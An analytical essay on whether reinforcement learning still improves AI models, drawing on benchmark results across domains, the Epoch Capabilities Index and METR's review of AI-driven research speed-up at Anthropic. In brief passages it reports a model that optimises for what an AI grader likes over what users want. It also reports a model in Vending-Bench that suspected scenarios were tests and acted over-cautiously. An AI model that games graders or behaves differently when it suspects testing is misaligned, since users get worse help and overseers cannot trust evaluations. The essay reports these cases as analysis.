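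Computer use was still improving after scores on OSWorld-Verified had stopped showing it. In June, four Claude models scored between 83.4% and 85.4% on that test, although the same four were 11 points apart on SWE-bench Pro. The narrow range may reflect flaws in the test rather than a plateau in computer use. Digitalic reports that Epoch AI found about 10% of the tasks depend on live web data, and every model fails a task whose answer key is outdated. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

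If reinforcement learning had reached its limit in a domain, scores would stay flat on a test with many unsolved problems, even after a laboratory had trained much more on that kind of work. Outsiders can rarely check for this because they can see the scores but usually not the amount of training.

### One upgrade, uneven gains

Anthropic's upgrade to Fable 5.2 shows that one company's progress can be uneven across domains. The robot and software-engineering rows below compare Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1, using scores from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The freelance row compares it with Opus 5.5. The other rows, from Mowshowitz, compare it with the best earlier Claude model.

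| Test | Before | Fable 5.2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo (simulated two-armed robot) | 27.6% | 64.9% | +37.3 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | About 21% | 41.3% | About +20 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 56.3% | 69.9% | +13.6 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 42.5% | 51.4% | +8.9 |
| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 63% | 67% | +4 |
| OSWorld 2.1, strict scoring (computer use) | 53% | 55% | +2 |
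| Legal Agent Benchmark | 6.4% | 7.2% | +0.8 |
| PhysicianBench (medicine) | 68% | 64% | −4 |

Not all of these gains come from training. Mowshowitz attributes the one on AutomationBench essentially to spending more compute per task.

Different laboratories' models have different strengths, so at least part of the unevenness between domains comes from what each laboratory chooses to work on rather than from the nature of the work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows OpenAI's model ahead of Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 domains and found much the same of GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall but was bad at software engineering.

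Those choices are based on commercial value. Kan and colleagues left government and real estate out of their test because they expect the best models to matter most in a few valuable fields, and think many tasks already aren't worth the price of Fable 5.2. A laboratory has little reason to buy environments for work whose customers would be satisfied with a cheaper model. Some domains may lag for that reason alone, even if training would greatly improve models' performance in them.

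### Computer use and grindability

Dwarkesh Patel offered another explanation in a June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning on the job. He argued that a domain must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a laboratory can run many rollouts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can be reset. An online order is easy to check, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Website clones solve this problem, but he considered them too laborious to build at scale. He expected computer use to improve a great deal once models could write faithful clones themselves.

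Computer use had already improved a great deal when he wrote. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified in March 2026, above the human score and almost 28 points above GPT-5.2. Replicas of popular websites also already existed. HackerNoon's *Can Your AI Actually Use a Computer?* describes a 2025 collection of 112 tasks on copies of sites such as Amazon and DoorDash, with a reward function for each kind of result.

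However, OSWorld-Verified scores overstate how well models handle a screen. Epoch AI noted that many of the benchmark's tasks take fewer than ten steps, an agent can solve about 15% from the command line, and another 30% allow shortcuts through Python scripts. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to see where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. Common errors included misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the current goal. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) reports that agents also remain well behind people on long tasks across computers, phones and the web.

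Misplaced clicks suggest a cause other than a lack of environments. Patel himself mentions that pretraining includes much less good visual data than text, and that video quickly fills a model's context. Further training could improve clicking, but a base model that reads screens poorly would need more of it.

MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, suggests that models still have plenty to learn from RL on Mac tasks. Its developers made it practical to practice these tasks repeatedly. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) explains that each virtual machine starts in about 30 seconds, many run at once on one server, and a script checks the final state. The best combination of model and software solved 85.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but only 58.6% all four times. It therefore had mixed results on about 27% of the tasks,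 or roughly 180, and these are the tasks that give RL a training signal.

The same test shows how much people can raise an agent's score by writing instructions in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 89.4% of tasks that matched one of the software's ready-made recipes, compared with 55.9% for an agent that had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. On tasks without a matching recipe, the advantage disappeared. A company that reports a high score with such software may therefore have improved its recipes more than its model.

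Patel's argument fits the timing fairly well, since laboratories bought hundreds of cloned sites and scores rose. That doesn't prove the clones caused the rise, because OpenAI's base models were also starting to improve around then. Most likely, laboratories applied RL to computer use late and it can still produce gains there, though weak visual pretraining makes each gain harder to achieve.

### Law and medicine

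Models score very low on the Legal Agent Benchmark, in large part because a submission passes only if it meets every requirement. Anthropic's June results, quoted in Hacker News' *System Card* discussion, show that Mythos 5 met 92.0% of the individual requirements but fully passed only 16.9% of the tasks.

If each task has 21 requirements and the model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one, the pass rate is that chance raised to the 21st power.

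| Requirements missed | Tasks fully passed |
|---|---|
| 16% | 3% |
| 8% | 17% |
| 4% | 42% |
| 2% | 65% |

The model makes half as many errors in each row as in the one above, but the pass rate barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. Errors in real submissions aren't independent, so the true numbers will differ, but a pass rate below 10% clearly doesn't mean that a model has learned almost no law. The November scores are lower than the June scores, probably because the test or its grading changed, so the two sets don't form a trend.

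The change in the laboratories' ranking is more informative. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 2.1% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 10.4%, according to figures CodingFleet reproduces. By November, OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra passed a related test at more than twice Fable 5.2's rate and about a sixth of the cost, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports. A version configured for lawyers did better still. OpenAI went from far behind to well ahead in five months, so Anthropic's small gain can't be the most that current methods allow. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its improvement came from RL on legal tasks, but law looks more like a domain that laboratories had neglected than one where gains had run out.

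Medicine is a more likely example of poor returns from RL. AI labs have had physician-written rubrics since 2025, so they could have used RL on medical questions for well over a year. Yet Fable 5.2 gained only 4 points on HealthBench Professional, lost 2 on the general HealthBench and lost 4 on PhysicianBench. Anthropic attributed the PhysicianBench drop to noise, and the 4-point gain may also be noise.

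Other explanations are plausible. Doctors disagree about what a good answer should include, so a perfect score may be impossible. The HealthBench scores include a correction for length, which removes gains from longer answers. Anthropic may also have put little new medical training into this model. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need to know how practising doctors score on the same tests and how much medical RL each version received.

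### Office work and the gap between simulation and reality

Understanding AI explains the lag in most professions by analogy with robotics. A robot can learn to walk in a simulator because the floor doesn't react to it. Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate, because small errors in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can teach a technique that fails in reality. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. Programming and mathematics have almost no such gap, because a programming language follows the same rules in training as in use, and a proof that passes in Lean is likely to satisfy mathematicians. Almost every other office profession involves dealing with people, whom nobody can simulate accurately. Understanding AI therefore doubts that agents will spread through law, finance or architecture in 2027 the way they spread through software in 2026.

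On this view, the rise in GDPval scores is less impressive than it looks. In its tasks, a model receives a document, such as a spreadsheet of purchase orders, and returns another, such as a list of likely errors. It doesn't have to find out what a colleague really wants or persuade anyone to accept the result.

The Remote Labor Index is harder to dismiss because it uses projects that clients paid freelancers to do. Models' scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, which shows that gains extend beyond programming and mathematics and is strong evidence that progress on simulated tasks can carry over to paid work. But the index covers only the finished work, not winning clients or handling complaints, so it is weak evidence about jobs that consist mostly of dealing with people.

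Robotics also provides some evidence that a domain can improve without environments of its own, through transfer or a better base model. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 controlled real robots well enough to unscrew a bottle cap and solve a puzzle cube, and that its skills improved even on tasks the company had never explicitly trained it to do. However, Anthropic chose the demonstrations, and the 64.9% score on RoboDojo comes from a simulator.

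Models do worse on tests closer to ordinary employment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation sets for an employee. RL with AI graders may be part of the problem. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at producing what an AI grader will like and poor at working out what the user wanted, which this kind of training could cause.

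Simulations can also fail because the model recognises them. In Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending business, Fable 5.2 suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were traps. It ordered too cautiously and paid 40% more for its stock. Adding more simulated businesses to its training might make this worse, because the model would see even more complaints that are part of a test.

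### Real work inside the laboratories

Models also fall short of their benchmark results in software and AI research, where laboratories have trained them most. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks their own staff give to agents. The agents' success rate drops below 80% on tasks that would take a person more than about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks put those limits at roughly 6 and 9 hours, or 41 and 33 times as long. Naam adjusted OpenAI's 16-minute figure for unclear requests and faulty tools.

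Part of this gap comes from measuring task length differently. METR, whose tasks underlie the benchmark estimates, measures length by how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. If the laboratories' figures assume someone who knows the project, the remaining gap is only about three- to fourfold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when reviewers judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

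OpenAI describes the same work more favourably. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Success rates generally rose from January to July across tasks of different lengths. But agents still needed supervision on long tasks. People had to step in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

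Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied. That period may be unrepresentative because, from 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down and then restricted the service it used for training, and it paused RL on its newest models for two weeks.

A lack of RL can't easily explain a shortfall in coding and research, so Naam's data are stronger evidence for poor returns from RL than the slow progress in law is. Gains on clean training tasks may carry over only partly to requests that depend on a project's history and unstated goals.

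Naam's findings are compatible with the rise on the Remote Labor Index because the two measures set different standards. A model that matches a professional on 41% of freelance projects is far more useful than one that does so on 2.5%, but it would still fail his 80% test. RL could make such success more reliable, but to train a model on a messy request from a colleague, a laboratory would first have to recreate the project as it stood when the request was made and decide what counted as a good result.

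## What the speed-ups in overall capability say about the room left

If labs still had large gains to make from RL in 2025 and then began to make them, their models should have started improving faster. Progress has sped up twice, across the leading labs in 2024 and at Anthropic from about October 2025. The first speed-up came with reasoning models trained with RL, which probably caused much of it. METR attributes most of the second to AI systems that help with research. A late scale-up of RL at Anthropic could also explain how the second speed-up began, and the public evidence can't fully separate the two causes.

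### Greenblatt's forecast

In September 2025, Ryan Greenblatt responded to people who expected AI progress to jump suddenly above its trend. They argued that labs had scaled up RL compute but trained on poor environments, because good ones were hard to obtain quickly. They expected RL to work properly for the first time once labs had good environments.

Greenblatt replied in his Redwood Research post that labs had been improving their environments all along. He thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. The existing trend therefore included those gains, and labs would need to keep improving their environments just to stay on it.

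He made the same argument about AI progress in general. A straight line on a chart of capabilities is the sum of many advances, each of which seems to the people working on it like it should bend the line. He counted perhaps two advances in about 20 years that had massively broken the trend: deep learning at substantial scale, which began with the image-recognition network AlexNet, and, less certainly, large-scale generative pretraining, which began with GPT-1. He thought RL and reasoning models had probably put 2025 somewhat above trend, but by much less.

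Greenblatt also considered how he might be wrong. He expected only a modest net gain if labs had just begun to take environments seriously, because they would have to move people and money from projects that were almost as useful. Labs might also have made mistakes in their largest training runs and be about to fix them, but he estimated that even a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only about half a year of progress. He accepted that models might speed up progress by building their own training environments, but he expected this to happen gradually.

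Some commenters on the post were less sure that the trend already included these gains. One pointed out that labs are short of staff and of ways to test ideas, so they can easily leave a good opportunity unused. Another noted that Anthropic took about a year and a half to match OpenAI's early chatbots, and Google took more than two years. By that standard, labs would start doing RL well only in 2026 or 2027. A third expected a sudden leap in computer use once somebody assembled a large enough set of graphical tasks with clear success criteria.

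### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To test the forecast, we need a measure that covers several years, and models get close to the maximum score on individual benchmarks too quickly for that. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks (more than 40, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark). It uses a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

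Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out the calculation for a mathematics index on the same scale. The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the benchmark's difficulty, the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope a sets how sharply scores rise around that point. A program fits all these values together so that the expected scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as enough of them overlap to connect the models.

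When a is 1, the formula gives these scores:

| Ability minus difficulty | Expected score |
|---|---|
| −2 | 12% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 4 | 98% |

Each row is the same increase in ability, but the last one adds only 10 points to the score. The index can therefore keep rising steadily while scores on any one benchmark flatten near 100%, as long as harder benchmarks still separate the best models.

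Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A 10-point gain is the same change in the formula anywhere on the scale, but it may not be equally useful. So "twice as fast" means twice as many index points a year, which may not mean twice as much improvement in real work.

### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier models' scores on the ECI and three other measures, then checking how well each curve predicted the scores of later models. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted the scores best. Reasoning models started higher, and their line was about two to three times as steep.

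The best ECI score across all labs at any given time shows a similar change. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Matheus Popst quotes an earlier Epoch AI finding that the pace of improvement nearly doubled in 2024. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first version of o1.

The faster rise in the ECI is the clearest sign in the overall record that RL can change the pace of progress. AI assistance probably didn't cause it. Popst doubts that AI sped up any lab researcher until models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 arrived, at least 18 months after the speed-up began. But Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, labs also began to use more inference compute and have models write out their reasoning. The ECI can't show how much of the speed-up came from each change.

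The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL hasn't focused on working under such tight limits. It considers programming and mathematics, which dominate the other three measures, natural targets for RL. That would fit the uneven transfer seen in smaller experiments. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

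### How the forecast turned out

Whether growth in 2025 was on trend depends on which years are used to fit the trend. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons had grown over 2025 at a rate consistent with historical trends. *METR Time Horizons* reached a different conclusion from the same update by comparing a recent rate of tenfold a year with METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. Growth in 2025 looks exceptional against a trend fitted to earlier years, but a trend fitted to 2024 and 2025 already includes the effect of reasoning models.

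By November 2026, the best ECI score was ahead of even the faster trend. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI reported later that month that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have put the best score at about 167.5, so Fable 5.2 was between five and six months ahead of that trend.

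That is a real departure from the trend, though not a huge one after 15 months. Greenblatt's forecast was also about a particular cause, so above-trend progress counts against his argument only if it came from better environments or from RL more generally.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on the cause comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on pretraining, RL, compute and unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. The doubled pace they reported applies to well-specified tasks. The range of 1.3 to 3 times is a judgement based on all the evidence, including what METR couldn't publish.

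The main published estimate is narrower and comes from METR, which used Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models, whose training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading is harder to defend with the newer models included.

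Anthropic reserved the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR could still publish its conclusions, including that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, a figure METR considers very uncertain. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI adds about 0.8 and everything else about 0.2.

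The case for that figure rests partly on ruling out other explanations for the speed-up. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster. According to Rodriguez's summary of the findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. She also quotes an Anthropic researcher who said people had found promising directions simply by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. Anthropic's figures show that by August, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, with people supervising.

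Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from quick polls, and people can finish individual tasks much faster without the company's models improving that much faster. Researchers may still have to wait for experiments to run, for example.

According to METR's list of limitations, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where RL is easiest to apply. METR also notes that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace afterwards look like a speed-up.

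Toby Ord questioned the size of the speed-up because Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off improvement. Allowing for that, he says, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR's conclusion didn't rest mainly on those scores, which were just the part of the evidence Anthropic had left unredacted. Both points are reasonable, but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence that Shlegeris relies on. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) said the report "is missing too much".

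Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give competitors a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

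METR saw no strong diminishing returns, which may be its most relevant finding for the dispute about RL. It found no shortage of compute, data or algorithmic progress that seemed likely to stop further gains within 12 months. If RL at Anthropic had been close to exhausted, the RL data would have been an obvious place to see it. But METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it isn't confident in its final assessment. The finding also concerns progress as a whole, so gains from RL could have been slowing while something else made up for it.

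### Large-scale RL as a rival explanation

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, with Anthropic about a year after OpenAI. That is what one would expect if large-scale RL doubles a lab's pace and Anthropic adopted it later. On this account, AI assistance isn't needed to explain Anthropic's speed-up, because OpenAI's came before AI was much help to researchers.

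The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | AI helps with research | RL arrived later at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When a lab speeds up | When its agents become useful to researchers, from about late 2025 | When it scales up RL, in 2024 at OpenAI and 2025 at Anthropic |
| OpenAI in 2026 | Speeds up again | Keeps roughly the pace it reached in 2024 |
| Another lab that scales up RL late | Speeds up only as far as its agents help | Has a speed-up of its own, perhaps twofold |
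| The faster pace at Anthropic | Continues, and may increase as agents improve | Stays level, and may fall once RL compute can grow only as fast as total compute |

### When Anthropic sped up

At the start of the speed-up, AI assistance was probably too weak to be the main cause. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's work by perhaps 15% to 20%, up from maybe 5% six months earlier. If the company was already improving its models 1.9 times as fast in February, and AI provided a 20% boost, other causes would have to account for a factor of about 1.6. *My picture of the present in AI*, published just before the Mythos announcement in April, gives higher estimates for research engineering alone, with a speed-up of 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times by the time it was published. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect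 on overall progress would have been smaller.

METR's conclusions allow for this. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. RL is a plausible cause of the early speed-up. In Patel's 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, said RL for language models had "finally worked", with conclusive results only in competitive programming and mathematics. In September 2025, a month before the pace changed, Anthropic was reportedly discussing spending more than $1 billion on RL environments.

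The dates don't fit this explanation perfectly, though. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, only about five months after OpenAI released the first version of o1. The explanation works only if Anthropic's early RL was too small to change its overall pace of improvement and the large scale-up came months later. That's possible, but Anthropic hasn't published the RL compute figures needed to check.

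METR's finding on compute doesn't rule it out either. As long as RL is a small part of total training compute, a lab can scale it up 100-fold within the normal growth of that total. METR saw separate data on RL, so it would probably have noticed such an increase, but its published findings don't include how quickly RL compute grew.

There is better public evidence that Anthropic was partly catching up. According to Benjamin Todd, outside analysts thought Mythos was in line with the trend on the ECI, which covers all the leading labs, while on Anthropic's own version it represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A reader pointed out that both comparisons used the same scores from Anthropic. The results differed because Mythos was far ahead of the trend in Anthropic's earlier models, but not of the trend across the whole industry.

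METR acknowledges that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models. It suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. His check supports the speed-up itself more than any particular cause.

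### Whether OpenAI sped up again

OpenAI provides the best available test of the rival explanation because it had already scaled up RL. If RL caused one speed-up per lab, OpenAI shouldn't have had another in 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI in August 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 174 in November 2026. That is a gain of about 19 points a year, roughly 1.4 times the trend of 14.

This suggests a second speed-up at OpenAI, smaller than the one METR found at Anthropic. But the calculation uses only two models, and an error of three points in one of the scores would reduce the pace to about 17 points a year. The speed-up could also have come from the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining during 2026.

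OpenAI's agents did become much more useful over the same period. In a November update on its research, OpenAI estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 35% at launching them. People remained central to the research.

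These success rates are hard to convert into a change in the pace of research. METR (2026) warned in July that working out how much of the progress comes from AI also requires estimating the contribution of other inputs. OpenAI's figures show that agents helped more in October than in March, but not how quickly its models would have improved without them.

The best ECI score can also rise above trend without any lab speeding up, if a lab that has been improving faster than the leader overtakes it. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a similar effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so their combined growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. But a change of leader can't fully explain the above-trend scores in late 2026, because OpenAI's newest model kept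 up with Anthropic's.

### How long the faster pace lasts

Neither explanation implies that Anthropic's pace must soon fall. The ECI trend that began in September 2024 has lasted more than two years, so a speed-up that starts with RL needn't be brief. Popst argues that the speed-up could still be temporary, because labs are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points and can't keep up that rate. Several companies say RL already uses as much compute as pretraining. The ECI shows no slowdown so far, though stronger base models may have delayed one.

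If AI assistance is now the main cause, the pace should keep rising as agents improve. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The two causes also overlap. One commenter on Greenblatt's post estimated that work on data and environments makes up about a third of AI research and development. When Claude writes a training task, repairs its grader or tests a change to the RL recipe, the benefit would be counted in a survey of causes as AI helping with research, even though it reaches the next model through RL. So METR's 80% can't be read as the share of progress that comes from something other than RL.

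Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but after METR's report he said he had been seriously wrong about the overall pace. His narrower claim about environments may still be right. If AI assistance caused most of the speed-up by improving every part of research, better environments alone didn't break the trend. If a late scale-up of RL started the speed-up at Anthropic, at least one large lab still had gains to make that its earlier trend didn't include, though other labs might already have made them.

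### What a steady trend can hide

Even if the ECI had stayed exactly on its trend of 14 points a year, RL could have been close to exhausted or had plenty of room left. The three columns of invented numbers below would all produce the same chart.

| Source of progress | First year | Second year, RL nearly exhausted | Second year, RL still productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8 points | 2 points | 8 points |
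| Pretraining | 2 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Everything else | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Total | 14 points | 14 points | 14 points |

A change of this kind may have happened at OpenAI, where post-training probably drove most of the progress until late 2025 and pretraining then began to improve quickly. Greenblatt's argument is a reason to expect such changes, since labs move people and compute to whatever looks most promising. When returns from one method fall, another can replace it without visibly changing the overall trend.

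RL could contribute the same gain each year but need much more compute to do it. If it adds 8 points in both years but needs ten times as much compute in the second, the chart won't show the difference, although the lab may not be able to afford a third year. To detect this, an outsider would need to know how much compute the lab used for RL each year and how much the same base model improved with each increase.

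The ECI also captures little of a model's progress in domains that few benchmarks cover. If a lab trained a model on insurance claims for the first time and raised the model's success rate from 25% to 75%, the model could become valuable to insurers while its ECI score stayed the same.
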